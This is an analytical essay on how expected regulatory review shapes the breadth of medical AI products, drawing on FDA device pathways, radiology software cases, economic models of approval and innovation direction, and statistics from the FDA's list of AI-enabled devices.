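# How regulatory anticipation shapes which AI capabilities developers choose to build

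## How approval rules can shape a product before anyone applies

Companies that make artificial intelligence (AI) for diagnosing disease generally need a regulator's permission to sell it, and they know much of what the regulator will ask long before they apply. Suppose a firm has trained a model on chest X-rays, and the model can detect a collapsed lung, a nodule, a misplaced tube and forty other findings. To sell it in the United States, the firm has to go through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and expects evidence for the uses the firm claims. Each additional finding requires more images and more expert labels to compare the software against, and it gives a reviewer another chance to object. The firm therefore has to choose whether to submit all of the findings or only four, and it might have decided a year earlier not to train the model on the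 hard ones at all.

Regulatory anticipation is choosing what to build in light of rules or reviews the developer expects to face later. Critics of the FDA argue that anticipating its reviews pushes developers toward narrow products that are easy to validate and away from general ones. If they are right, the same could happen with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, as rules for those models arrive. Medical regulation has a much longer record to examine than AI regulation.

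Regulatory anticipation requires an expectation definite enough to design around. It differs from compliance after the fact, in which a firm finishes its product and then rewrites the manual or runs one more test because a reviewer asked for it, without the rules having determined what it built. It also differs from general uncertainty about future law, which may lead a firm to delay or give up but gives it no particular reason to build one product instead of another. *The Regulation of Medical AI* (Stern, 2022) discusses the uncertainty a firm faces when it takes the first device of its kind through review. Stern's earlier work on medical devices linked that uncertainty to fewer novel products from small firms. In practice, anticipation and uncertainty overlap, because uncertainty is greatest where no precedent exists, and a developer can avoid it by staying close to something the regulator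 has already accepted.

A developer's forecast of the review shapes the product, and that forecast can be wrong. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA looked back at several years of clearances in one category of radiology software and found it had put every application on hold at some point, in each case partly over performance testing. Many of the applications came from firms that had won clearance for similar software before, so even experienced developers evidently forecast the review badly.

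Anticipating regulation can lead developers to seek review as well as avoid it. Stern describes manufacturers who word their claims to stay out of review, but also makers of "prescription digital therapeutics" (software treatments that a doctor prescribes) who seek it because they expect insurers to pay more readily for a reviewed product.

### The American device system

Most of the system depends on intended use, which is what the developer says the product is for. Software that a company offers for diagnosing disease is a medical device, while software for scheduling appointments usually is not. An indication is more specific than an intended use. It is the particular condition or finding for which a product has clearance. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) describes a process in which the manufacturer proposes an existing category that seems to fit, and the product takes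 on that category's risk level if the FDA does not dispute the choice.

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers low-risk devices such as tongue depressors, most of which need no application. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including most of the stand-alone medical software that the FDA reviews. The FDA can set testing and labeling requirements, called "special controls", for a particular type of Class II device. Class III covers the highest-risk devices, such as pacemakers. These normally require premarket approval, the most demanding route, for which a company typically has to supply clinical studies.

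The FDA explains in *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) that a new device automatically starts in Class III, however modest its risk. This default matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to build. Companies usually avoid Class III through the 510(k) route, by showing that their device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already on the market. The two devices must have the same intended use, but their technology may differ if the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and the difference raises no new kinds of question about safety or effectiveness.

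A company with no predicate can instead file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to place a new type of device in a lower class on evidence that it is safe and effective. If the FDA grants the request, later firms can use that device as their predicate. Triage software, which alerts doctors to urgent scans, became a category this way. In response to one company's request, the FDA issued an order on February 13, 2018 placing the device in Class II, and it later wrote the category into the federal code (FDA, 2020).

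The first firm to seek authorization for a new type of device does much of the work of establishing what good evidence looks like, which shortens the process for its competitors. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, a consultancy's tally, gives a median of 170.5 days for a traditional 510(k) in the second quarter of 2026. That quarter's two De Novo requests, which are for new types of device, took 328 and 485 days. Two cases are too few for a reliable average, but the difference gives developers a reason to design something that resembles a product already on sale.

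How much evidence the 510(k) route requires is disputed. The special controls for radiology software require test results, and for some products the results must show that doctors read scans better with the software than without it. Kim's complaint that the route has no testing requirements at all is therefore much too strong for radiology software, but it fits better in the many Class II categories that, by his account, have no special controls.

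### Detection, diagnosis and triage

The FDA sorts software that reads scans by what it does for the doctor. The 2020 reclassification order defines detection software. The federal code defines diagnostic software in *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* (eCFR), and FindLaw reproduces the rule for triage software.

| Type of software | What it does | Limits on its role | What testing must show |
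|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks parts of an image that may be abnormal | Not for triage or for recommending a diagnosis | Doctors read better with it |
| Diagnosis | Describes how suspicious a lesion is for cancer | The clinician makes the diagnosis | Doctors read better with it |
| Triage | Notifies clinicians of an urgent scan | May not mark the image or remove cases from the queue | Triage works, for example through faster review |

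A fourth category combines detection with diagnosis. The boundaries matter because a single model could plausibly do all of these jobs. A commenter on the 2020 order described three kinds of software: one that marks suspicious regions, one that gives a numerical measure of disease risk, and one that reorders a worklist. The FDA answered that they would probably belong in three different categories.

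Harrison.ai, whose Annalise Enterprise the FDA cleared as triage software in March 2026, had asked the agency to exempt some later products in these categories from 510(k) review if their maker already held a suitable clearance. The FDA refused on April 1. Carey reports the agency's view that testing software that finds something differs from testing software that scores a finding the user has pointed to, and that much of the work behind one indication may not carry over to another. The data have to represent the right patients, and the developer needs a suitable standard of truth to compare the output with.

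Under the requirements in the table, a developer who wants to show that doctors read better with the software has to study doctors as well as the software. For triage, the developer needs stand-alone tests and evidence that urgent cases reach a doctor sooner, but doesn't have to show that the doctor's reading improves. A firm whose model can both mark a finding and flag the scan may well find the triage claim cheaper to prove, and apply for that first.

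### What a rule might change

People who argue that regulation makes AI narrower may mean quite different effects. The deepest would be a change in research direction, with firms or whole fields working on different problems. Stern expects uncertainty about review to make firms less willing to start projects without regulatory precedent, but she bases this on other medical devices and did not measure it for AI.

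A rule might also change a model's underlying capability, meaning what it can do whether or not anyone offers that ability for sale. *AI and Health Care*, an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that chatbot developers hesitate to tune their models for medicine because the tuning could count as medical intent and bring the chatbot under FDA regulation. This is a plausible reading of the incentives. The essay's main example is ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT that can draw on a user's health records. The essay says OpenAI tailored the product narrowly to fit a legal exemption for general wellness software. However, it quotes nothing from OpenAI about its reasons, and the example is more about the uses OpenAI offers the product for than about what the model can do.

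A product's cleared scope is the set of functions that the regulator has allowed it to offer, and a company can narrow that scope without changing the model. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports the statement in Harrison.ai's petition that manufacturers often cut down their full product for the American market, seeking clearance only for certain types of images and narrowly defined tasks. Harrison.ai had a strong reason to stress this because it wanted an exemption, but it is also in a position to know.

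Finally, a rule may affect only where, or to whom, a company releases a product. Harrison.ai's petition offered to limit exempt software to sites that train their staff on the device, and the American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) supported that restriction. The FDA denied the petition, so the restriction never took effect. If it had, some hospitals could not have bought the software, but its code would have been the same everywhere.

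These effects are hard to tell apart from the outside. If a product marks four findings, a buyer cannot see whether the model recognizes only four or whether the company left the rest out of its application. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) gives the company's account of both what its Chest XRay product is cleared to detect and the model behind it. The American clearance covers four categories of finding: nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities in the center of the chest and at the roots of the lungs, and abnormalities in the space around the lungs. The product uses a foundation model, which DeepHealth trained broadly on chest X-rays so that it could build many functions on the same base. European customers already use the same model in a product that analyzes more than 2.8 million examinations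 a year.

The prospect of FDA review did not stop DeepHealth from building a broad model. A foundation model may even suit a system that grants permission piece by piece, since one large training effort can support many applications to the FDA. The choice of four categories could reflect the cost of review or what radiologists most wanted.

Kim finds a similar gap in Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, which alerts a physician to scans with signs of stroke. The FDA's entry for triage software limits such products to triage and notification, with no other information from the image analysis. Yet Kim reasons that the model must have learned to do something close to diagnosis in order to raise the alert. He fears that doctors will come to treat the alert as a diagnosis, and he suggests letting the FDA refuse clearance because of uses the manufacturer has not claimed. This would change developers' incentives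 considerably, because they can now label a broad model for a narrow use with little regulatory burden, but under Kim's proposal they might have to narrow the model too.

Some companies openly bring broader functions to the FDA. Aidoc's First Read drafts the text of a radiology report from a chest X-ray, and the FDA has given it Breakthrough Device Designation, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation is meant to help promising devices reach patients sooner, but it is not a clearance, so it is better evidence of what Aidoc wants to sell than of what the FDA will accept.

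### Narrow is not the same as verifiable

A narrow system performs one or a few defined tasks. A verifiable system is one whose important properties an outsider can check to a stated standard, by test, measurement or proof. People arguing about regulation often conflate the two.

Even with software that only looks for cancer on screening mammograms, which is about as narrow as medical AI gets, the doctor often cannot tell from the image whether a flagged spot is really cancer, as the FDA pointed out in rejecting Harrison.ai's petition. Finding out may take a biopsy. A developer can test the software before sale on patients whose diagnoses have already been settled by biopsy. That is expensive, but checking each result in use is much harder.

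A good test result also may not hold on new data. Kim cites a 2022 review of deep-learning systems for radiological diagnosis in which 70 of 86 did worse on data from outside their own training and validation sets. Accuracy fell by 5% or less for about half, and by more than 20% for a few. Even with a defined task, these systems still needed to be tested again on outside data.

General systems can also have some properties that are easy to check. For example, triage software must not mark the image or remove cases from the queue. An inspector could confirm both limits by examining the software's outputs and permissions, whether the model behind them recognized one condition or five hundred. This would not show that the alerts are accurate, but it would show that the software cannot mark the image or remove a case when an alert is wrong.

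An approval rule that adds to developers' burden with each claim they make encourages narrow claims, but only sometimes verifiable ones. A narrow claim may add little to that burden and still be hard to verify.

### What would developers have built under other rules?

The claim that a rule made a product narrow implies that the developer would otherwise have built or sold something broader, but nobody observes that broader product. A tool may also be narrow because hospitals want help with one bottleneck, or because good data labels exist for only some diseases. Payment matters too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of regulation because, as the American College of Radiology notes, the criteria for the main category of American billing codes include FDA clearance or approval wherever the law requires it.

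Kim observes that nearly all AI devices are in Class II and suggests that developers may be choosing products that fit there to avoid premarket approval. But the same pattern would appear if developers had never considered the classes. Software that advises a radiologist might belong in Class II on its merits, and the FDA has also changed which software falls in which class. Until 2020, it kept several kinds of detection software in Class III, including software for detecting breast cancer on mammograms and lung nodules on X-rays.

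DeepHealth's European product comes a little closer to the missing comparison because the model is the same but the regulator is different. Hospitals and insurers also differ, however, so even a difference between what the company sells in Europe and in the US would not by itself show how much the FDA influenced it.

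## What economic theory predicts about the breadth of regulated products

An economic model can isolate the regulator's effect by having the same hypothetical developer choose a product under one rule and then under another, which a comparison of DeepHealth's two markets cannot do. The developer's choice depends mostly on what happens to a product when some parts pass review and others fail.

### A small model of breadth

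Suppose a developer can give a product any number of functions, n. Each function is worth 1 if it reaches the market, and each passes review with probability p, independently of the rest. One failure blocks the whole application. The numbers in this illustration are invented and don't estimate how any real regulator behaves.

All n functions pass with probability pⁿ, so the expected value of the product is n × pⁿ. Each extra function makes the product worth more if it passes but less likely to pass. With p = 0.9, each extra function cuts the chance of passing by a tenth, while the value of a product that passes doubles from one function to two but rises by only 5% from 20 to 21. Expected value peaks at about 3.49 with nine or ten functions and falls with each function after the tenth. A product with 10 functions has a 35% chance of passing, and one with 124 has about 2 chances in a million.

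If the developer must also pay a validation cost of 0.1 per function, whatever the reviewer decides, the best number of functions falls to seven.

| Functions | Chance that all pass | Expected profit if one failure blocks everything | Expected profit if the developer can drop failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 66% | 2.22 | 3.20 |
| 7 | 48% | 2.65 | 5.60 |
| 10 | 35% | 2.49 | 8.00 |
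| 20 | 12% | 0.43 | 16.00 |
| 124 | 0.0002% | −12.40 | 99.20 |

In the last column, the only change is that the developer can drop a failing function and sell the rest. Each function then brings in 0.9 on average and costs 0.1, however many others there are, so the developer earns the most by building all of them. The review is equally strict in both columns and the same share of functions fails, so the narrower product in the other column results from the all-or-nothing decision.

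The result also depends on whether functions pass or fail independently. The functions of a single AI model may share strengths and faults. In the extreme case, they all pass or all fail together, and a product with 124 functions has the same 90% chance of passing as a product with one. If p, the chance that each function passes, rises from 90% to 99%, the best number of functions under the all-or-nothing rule rises from seven to 78, so small gains in predictability could matter more to breadth than large cuts in cost.

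Real reviews fall somewhere between the two columns. Carey's account of radiology products that the FDA cleared after putting their applications on hold suggests that a problem often delays a product rather than ending it. A developer can also split a broad product into several applications. If each application carries a fixed cost of 0.5 on top of the validation costs, a developer with many functions to clear does best to submit them three at a time, though pairs do almost as well. Every clearance would then look narrow even though the developer had built a broad model and meant to sell all of it.

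### Research aimed at an approver

The small model treats the chance of passing as fixed, but in practice a developer can gather more evidence or give up when early results disappoint. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models that choice, with drug trials as its main application.

In this model a product is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. The developer pays for research as it proceeds. Everyone sees the results, so the developer and the approver share a belief about how likely the product is to be good. The developer earns the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. The approver gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. If the gain is 1 and the loss is 3, for example, the approver breaks even on approval when both believe the product is 75% likely to be good.

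The developer wants approval and has no separate interest in the truth, so it stops researching when the belief is either high enough to win approval or too low for further research to be worth the cost. If the approver demands a higher belief, approval takes more research, so the developer abandons the project sooner after bad news. A tougher standard therefore produces more evidence about products that succeed and less about those that are abandoned.

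Henry and Ottaviani consider a single project and don't discuss breadth, but their result extends to it fairly naturally. In their model, a developer never begins research on a product that starts below the abandonment point. If the approver judges a broad product as a whole, the product has more ways to fail, so it may well start below that point even though one of its functions, submitted alone, would start above it. The developer would then test only that function. Like the small model's result, this depends on the approver judging the functions jointly.

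Henry and Ottaviani also compare kinds of approver, with findings more favorable to ambitious products. One kind can keep asking for more evidence after seeing the results. Because the developer pays for the research, this approver tends to ask for a lot, and a developer who expects this gives up early. Another kind commits to a standard before the research starts. Henry and Ottaviani show that this approver should choose a lower standard than it would otherwise have insisted on, because the developer will then do more research. Both sides do at least as well as without the commitment, and the developer is willing to start research on a wider range of projects, including some with poorer initial prospects.

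They treat the FDA's drug review since 1962 as an example of such commitment. The special controls for some types of Class II software probably work in a similar way, because a firm can read in advance what testing the FDA will expect. But part of the benefit in the model comes from the lower standard, not just from clarity, so publishing a very demanding standard might not have the same effect. In the model, when research is expensive enough, society does even better if the approver cannot send the developer back for more evidence, because developers then abandon fewer good products.

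### Races toward easy projects

Developers may choose modest products even without regulation. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find that competing firms race toward easy projects of lower value. Firms also take on difficult projects when they can keep a larger share of the value, which can be inefficient too. Bryan and Lemus argue that correcting these choices requires a policy that accounts for inventions firms could have made but didn't. Such inventions are hard to account for, and it is hard to identify the broader product a rule prevented for the same reason.

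Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, give an example from a pandemic. A vaccine is worth 10 and a treatment is worth 6, but whichever comes second adds only half its value. Society therefore gets 13 if the vaccine comes first (10 + 3) and 11 if the treatment does (6 + 5). However, firms can develop the treatment faster.

If firms can find treatments twice as fast as vaccines, multiplying value by speed gives 12 for the treatment and 10 for the vaccine, so a firm that mainly wants to be first prefers the treatment. The distortion in the model equals this difference multiplied by the number of rivals, so it is 2 with one rival and 20 with ten. A firm with many rivals has little chance of making the second invention, so it cares mostly about winning the first race. It also ignores that a quick treatment reduces the value of a later vaccine.

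In the model, lighter regulation can lead firms to develop less ambitious products. If it lowers the cost of entry equally for every project, more firms enter and the race toward easy projects intensifies. A reform that lowered the cost of bringing only the difficult project to market would also make that project relatively more attractive, which would counteract this effect.

Bryan and colleagues applied the model to pharmaceutical firms in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic, before governments introduced large vaccine subsidies. They estimate that 74 percent more firms would have worked on vaccines in the socially best allocation. In their analysis, most of the gap came from firms earning less than the full social value of a vaccine, and racing accounted for the 10.2 percent that remained when firms in the model captured all of that value.

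In medical AI, a tool that finds one condition is quicker to build than a system that reads the whole scan. A crowded market would therefore contain many narrow tools even without regulatory review. Review could further favor narrow tools if it delays broad systems more, but the number of narrow tools alone cannot show how large this effect is. Profit margins may also influence what firms build, in a different direction. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) shows that firms put too much research into technologies with higher markups, and suggests that this favors cures over prevention in health care.

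### Rules that favor one path over another

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models government intervention in the choice between two technologies. Scientists divide their effort between the two over two periods, and success on either one improves it by one step. Either technology might turn out to be harmful, but people learn this only by using it. Without intervention, firms and scientists ignore the harm because it falls on others.

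Suppose each step of progress is worth 1, and first-period use reveals that A does harm worth 1.5. The first version of A is not worth using, since its benefit is smaller than its harm. A second version, with a benefit of 2, would be. The government can respond in four ways:

- It can ban the use of A. Scientists can then earn nothing from improving A, and all of them move to B if B has not also proved harmful.
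- It can ban research on A. Scientists move in the same way, but firms may go on using the harmful first version.
- It can tax the use of A by the amount of the harm. Firms drop the first version, and some scientists may keep working toward the second.
- It can make firms liable for harm after it happens. Firms then also weigh the possible harm of B, which nobody has yet confirmed and which the government therefore does not tax.

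Gans ranks liability at least as high as the tax, the tax at least as high as a ban on use, and a ban on use above a ban on research. The higher-ranked instruments are better because they leave open the chance that a harmful technology improves enough to be worth having. Because of that chance, it can be right to put more research into a technology after learning that it is harmful.

The ranking depends on the size of the harm. If A did harm worth more than 2, even the second version would be a net loss, and the case for a ban would be stronger. Liability also works less well when a firm causes more harm than it can pay for. The model caps the penalty at what the parties gained from the technology, and even then liability does at least as well as the tax. For catastrophic harm from AI, though, the size of the harm and the firm's limited ability to pay are both reasons not to rely on liability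 alone.

Both paths in the model are general-purpose technologies, and neither is narrower than the other. The model gives a prediction about breadth only if we assume that one path leads to general systems and the other to narrow ones, and that the rule falls mainly on the general path. A ban would then move research toward narrow systems. Medical approval also differs from the model's bans, which follow evidence of harm from actual use, because a medical regulator withholds permission until it has evidence from before general sale. Gans notes that there is more reason for caution about early adoption if research can reveal harm before use.

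Gans's model is incomplete as a model of anticipation because scientists know the rule when they choose their second-period research, but the prospect of it does not affect their first-period research. Gans leaves firms' strategic behavior ahead of regulation to later work. The model is better evidence about where research goes once a rule is known than about how early research starts to shift before the rule.

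### Rules that fall on only part of the chain

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models how AI developers act when they anticipate regulation. The regulator announces minimum safety levels before anyone invests. A generalist then builds a general-purpose model, a specialist adapts it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. Both can spend money on safety, and in the simplest version revenue rises with the safety of the finished product.

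The paper's worked case sets the revenue and cost terms to 1, and we can suppose the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the generalist brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Now suppose the regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.49. The product already exceeds that level, but the requirement lets the generalist spend nothing on safety and rely on the specialist to provide all of it. The specialist complies because its revenue of 0.245 just covers its cost of about 0.240, and the final product reaches 0.49 instead of 0.5.

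The drop is small in this example, but it comes from a rule meant to raise safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this simple type where both companies receive part of the revenue, some floor on the specialist will lower safety. The floor has to be weak, meaning below the level of safety the companies would have reached without it. In a larger simulated case with three specialists and performance as a second attribute, a floor on the specialists alone lowered safety for two of the three.

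Rules on both companies can do much better. With a floor of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, and the same equal split, final safety doubles from 0.5 to 1. Each company's profit also rises, from about 0.19 to 0.25. Each company would have liked the other to invest more but could not rely on a promise to do so, and the rule makes that promise credible. The higher profit gives companies a reason to ask for regulation, though they might also have less public-spirited reasons.

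The FDA's system resembles the one-sided rule in that the firm selling a medical product has to produce the evidence, even if another company built the underlying AI model. The generalist might respond by leaving medical validation to its customers. This would not necessarily make the general model narrower, since its owner could keep every capability and avoid the medical claim, and the narrow products would come from the specialists. This extends the economic model's logic but is not one of its results, because the economic model includes safety and performance rather than the number of functions.

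### Why approval might encourage broader products

Approval can raise demand as well as burden firms, because a buyer who cannot judge a product may trust one that has passed a credible review. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models a firm and a regulator. Neither knows the true quality of a product, although the firm has a better estimate. The firm can run up to two experiments before applying, and everyone sees the results. The regulator has a higher standard than the firm.

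If a product's record amounts to 4 successes in 10 trials, its estimated quality is 0.40. The firm would be willing to sell it as it is, but if the regulator requires a slightly higher estimate, the firm has to run another trial. One success would raise the estimate to 5 in 11, or about 0.45. The approval requirement thus makes the firm produce information it would not otherwise have paid for, and users face less uncertainty about approved products. In the model, they use such products more and switch more readily to better ones, even if they are not risk-averse.

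Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their model has a regulator dealing with one firm, separates users' choices from the regulatory stage, and omits some of the costs of approval. They show that approval can increase use, but not that the gain always exceeds the cost.

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) found both effects in coronary stents, small tubes that hold open the arteries of the heart. It compared the United States with the European Union from 2004 to 2013, when American approval required evidence of effectiveness and European approval required only evidence of safety. Doctors had an average of 11 stents to choose from in the United States and 39 in the European Union. The 81 percent of European products that never reached the American market made up only 23 percent of the stents that European doctors used, so they were less popular on average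 than the products that did reach it.

The demand effect appeared in Europe, where doctors gradually used a stent more while it was going through American trials, and its use became less volatile. Stents outside those trials showed neither pattern. Firms sent their better stents to the American trials, but the results fit learning from the trials better than a difference in quality. The two groups started with similar levels of uncertainty, and only the stents in the trials became more predictable. Grennan and Town estimate that the best policy for stents would require 16 to 17 months more testing before sale than Europe did, which is close to the American requirement.

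A stent does one job, so this evidence concerns the number of products on the market, not the number of functions in each. Suppose, in the small model, that approval doubles the value of every function from 1 to 2 because hospitals trust what the regulator has cleared. If one failure still blocks the whole application, the best number of functions rises only from seven to eight. Higher demand would bring in developers who had stayed out, but it would do little to broaden what they submit. If developers can drop failed functions one at a time, the higher price makes it worth building functions that were previously too expensive to validate, so higher demand could increase breadth much more.

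A clear approval path can have a larger effect on how broad a product developers attempt. Consider an investor choosing between a broad product worth 10 after approval and a narrow one worth 3. The broad product needs a study costing 6, and the narrow one needs a study costing 1. There are two plausible study designs, and the reviewer will accept only one. If nobody knows which, the developer tries one and runs the other if the first is rejected, so on average it pays for one and a half studies. The expected profit is then 1 for the broad product and 1.5 for the narrow one, so the investor funds the narrow one. If the accepted design were known in advance, the profits would be 4 and 2, and the investor would fund the broad one.

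If the regulator announces the acceptable design in advance, the profits become 4 and 2, and the investor funds the broad product, even though the required evidence is no weaker. The announcement saves the most money on the product with the most expensive study, which will often be the more ambitious one. These numbers are again invented, and the investor would have chosen the broad product without the announcement if its study were cheap enough. But the example illustrates why counting regulatory requirements is a poor way to judge how much a regime discourages ambition.

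### What anticipation should look like from outside

The theories make different predictions about whether anticipated regulation makes products broader or narrower, so the evidence has to come from what developers do. Anticipation should have observable signs in their behavior, although each sign could have other causes.

One sign of this effect is the same AI model being sold with more functions in some countries than in others. If a company offers many functions where it can drop those that fail or faces lighter review, and few where each claim is costly, the small economic model would explain the difference. The comparison is strongest when the software version and date are the same, since a company may have reached one market earlier. As with DeepHealth, the comparison is better evidence of what has been cleared for sale than of what the AI can do.

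Products may also cluster just inside a regulatory threshold. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the developer stops as soon as it has enough evidence for approval, and in Laufer and colleagues' model, companies often do exactly the minimum. A developer facing a limit on speed or computing power has a similar reason to stop slightly short of it. This would produce too many products just below the limit and too few just above it. Engineers' preference for round numbers could produce the same pattern, so the evidence is more convincing if the pattern appears after the rule does or moves when the regulator changes the limit.

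Timing can help separate anticipation from compliance. A developer that changes its plans after a regulator announces a rule, but before the rule applies, is responding to an expectation. Rogers's study of reclassified medical devices draws on regulatory changes of this kind. Similar products that the rule does not cover are a useful comparison. An announcement can also produce a misleading burst of activity if firms hurry to release products under the old rules. If an industry has known for years what is coming, the response may be over before the announcement, which would make the measured effect too small.

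The last trace of regulatory anticipation is imitation after a first clearance. Once one firm has obtained a De Novo classification, later firms have an easier path than the first did, a difference that Stern's study of pioneer devices examines from the first firm's side. A wave of similar applications would fit regulatory anticipation, but it would also fit a race toward a product that the first firm had shown to be profitable. The details of the applications could help distinguish these explanations. Firms responding to the market would copy the kind of product and compete on what it can do, while those anticipating the regulator's response would also copy the first device's intended use, indications and study design, even where their own software could do more.

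## What the FDA's list of AI devices shows

The FDA's public list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorized is the most obvious place to look for the signs of anticipation that the theories predict. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries in the version the agency updated on September 4, 2026. The authorizations run from September 1995 to June 2026, but three-fifths date from 2023 or later. The FDA authorized 18 devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025.

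Each entry is one authorization, so a product gets another entry when the FDA clears a new version of its software. When Alshahrani grouped the versions together, 1,195 devices remained.

### Specialties, routes and makers

The FDA assigns each application to a review panel that roughly matches a medical specialty. Radiology has about three-quarters of the entries.

| Review panel | Entries | Share of the list | Share of the panel's entries that used De Novo or premarket approval |
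|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 1,230 | 76.2% | 1.5% |
| Cardiovascular | 154 | 9.5% | 6.5% |
| Neurology | 73 | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Anesthesiology | 30 | 1.9% | 13.3% |
| Gastroenterology and urology | 27 | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| Hematology | 22 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Twelve other panels | 78 | 4.8% | 29.5% |
| All | 1,614 | 100% | 3.8% |

The remaining 96.2% of entries came through the 510(k) route. Alshahrani points out that this is the standard route for moderate-risk devices of every kind, so the figure by itself is weak evidence about AI developers' choices.

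Some large specialties barely appear. Pathology has ten entries, obstetrics and gynecology has five, and ear, nose and throat medicine has one. *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* (Golshani and Joseph, 2026) found none under a psychiatric panel through 2025, but cautions that the FDA may have authorized some psychiatric tools under other panels. Radiology's share peaked at 85.7% in 2020–2022 and has been 76.8% since.

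Most companies on the list have only one product there. Alshahrani merged subsidiaries into 559 companies, of which 325 had a single entry and 386 had a single device when versions of the same device were counted together. Golshani and Joseph, who counted every company name separately, found that 502 of 740 had a single authorization. They suggest this could be because the industry is young or because the cost of going back to the FDA keeps small firms from doing so. Nearly half of Alshahrani's companies first appeared in 2023 or later, and many of them have had little time to bring a second product, which favors the explanation that the industry is young.

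Stern studied the companies behind 303 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and the third quarter of 2022. Privately held firms made more than 60% of the devices. American addresses accounted for 46.5% of the applications, compared with two-thirds for medical devices in general, and Israel and Japan were the next largest sources. Stern argues that clear rules matter more to such firms because they tend to have less experience with the FDA. That could make a close copy of an existing product especially attractive to them.

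### What the software does

A device's specialty is a poor guide to what it does, so Singh and colleagues (2025) built a taxonomy of 1,016 authorizations, which they grouped into 736 devices. According to Carey's *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices*, they first checked whether all the devices under each FDA product code, the agency's label for a type of device, must do the same job or could differ. For example, everything under the code for triage software does triage. They then recorded each device's clinical purpose, the kind of data its AI takes in, and what the AI does with the data.

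Researchers found that 84.1% of devices help assess patients, and the rest help with treatment, such as planning surgery or radiotherapy. In 85.6% of devices, the AI analyzes data. In the others it helps produce data, for example by sharpening an image or guiding the person holding an ultrasound probe. Of the devices that analyze data, 65% (about 56% of all devices) locate or measure something, such as outlining an organ on a scan and calculating its volume. Triage accounts for 12.9% of the analysis devices, and detection, diagnosis and the combination of the two for less than 8% each. Only three devices work from electronic health records.

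These shares depend heavily on how the coders define the categories. Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026), in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, sorted 1,357 FDA entries and put only 5.7% under measurement and 57.5% under interpreting images and signals. Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from software that outlines anatomy, which Singh and colleagues count as measurement and Rowe and colleagues count as interpretation.

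Neither scheme counts how many findings a device covers, which is mainly what the argument about narrowness concerns. *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, by Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues, comes a little closer, reporting that 35.4% of radiology devices had uses in more than one body system. But even this is a loose measure of breadth, because a program that removes noise from any scan would fit that description while doing only one job.

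The mix of functions has been changing. Scanners with built-in AI, which typically reconstructs images or reduces noise, rose from 14.2% of entries in 2016–2019 to 29.6% in 2020–2022, and have made up about a quarter since. Neurology went from six entries in 2020–2022 to 53 from 2023 to mid-2026, mostly for guiding surgery and for analyzing brain activity and sleep. Over the same periods, gastroenterology and urology went from four entries to 22, 16 of them for finding polyps during a colonoscopy. Alshahrani also counted 80 product codes that first appeared on the list from 2023 onward, compared with 23 in the three years before. Developers are bringing more kinds of device to the FDA, although each kind may still be narrow.

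### What "easily validated" means in practice

Developers appear to have validated most devices on the list by measuring accuracy on stored cases. A developer collects old scans, has experts label them, and checks how often the software's output matches the labels. The developer can repeat this test whenever the software changes, and it costs much less than a prospective study, which follows new patients as they come in.

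*FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, a review of authorizations through June 2024, examined the public documents for 717 radiology devices. Only 5% had undergone prospective testing, and only 8% had been tested with a human using the software. A low figure is to be expected, because the FDA asks for evidence that software improves doctors' readings mainly when the software is for detection or diagnosis, and most products on the list do something else. Loganathan and colleagues looked across all specialties for any reference to prospective validation and found it for fewer than 20% of devices.

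Evidence that patients do better with these devices is rarer still. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, followed the links from the FDA's summaries to a public registry of clinical trials and found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices. In 28 of those trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for health. In three it was a process, such as staff efficiency, and in three it was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Radiology had 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials.

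Three is best read as a minimum, because the search would have missed unregistered studies, trials that the FDA's pages did not link to, and anything companies did not disclose. Abulibdeh and colleagues also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so they cannot say whether AI devices are unusual. Even so, the true number would have to be very many times higher for outcome trials to be a normal part of bringing these products to market.

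Even a well-tested device can be accurate without benefiting patients. Lee and Youn (2026) note in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* that randomized trials have found that colonoscopy software helps doctors detect more adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. That is much stronger evidence than a test on stored video, but it doesn't show how many cancers the software prevents.

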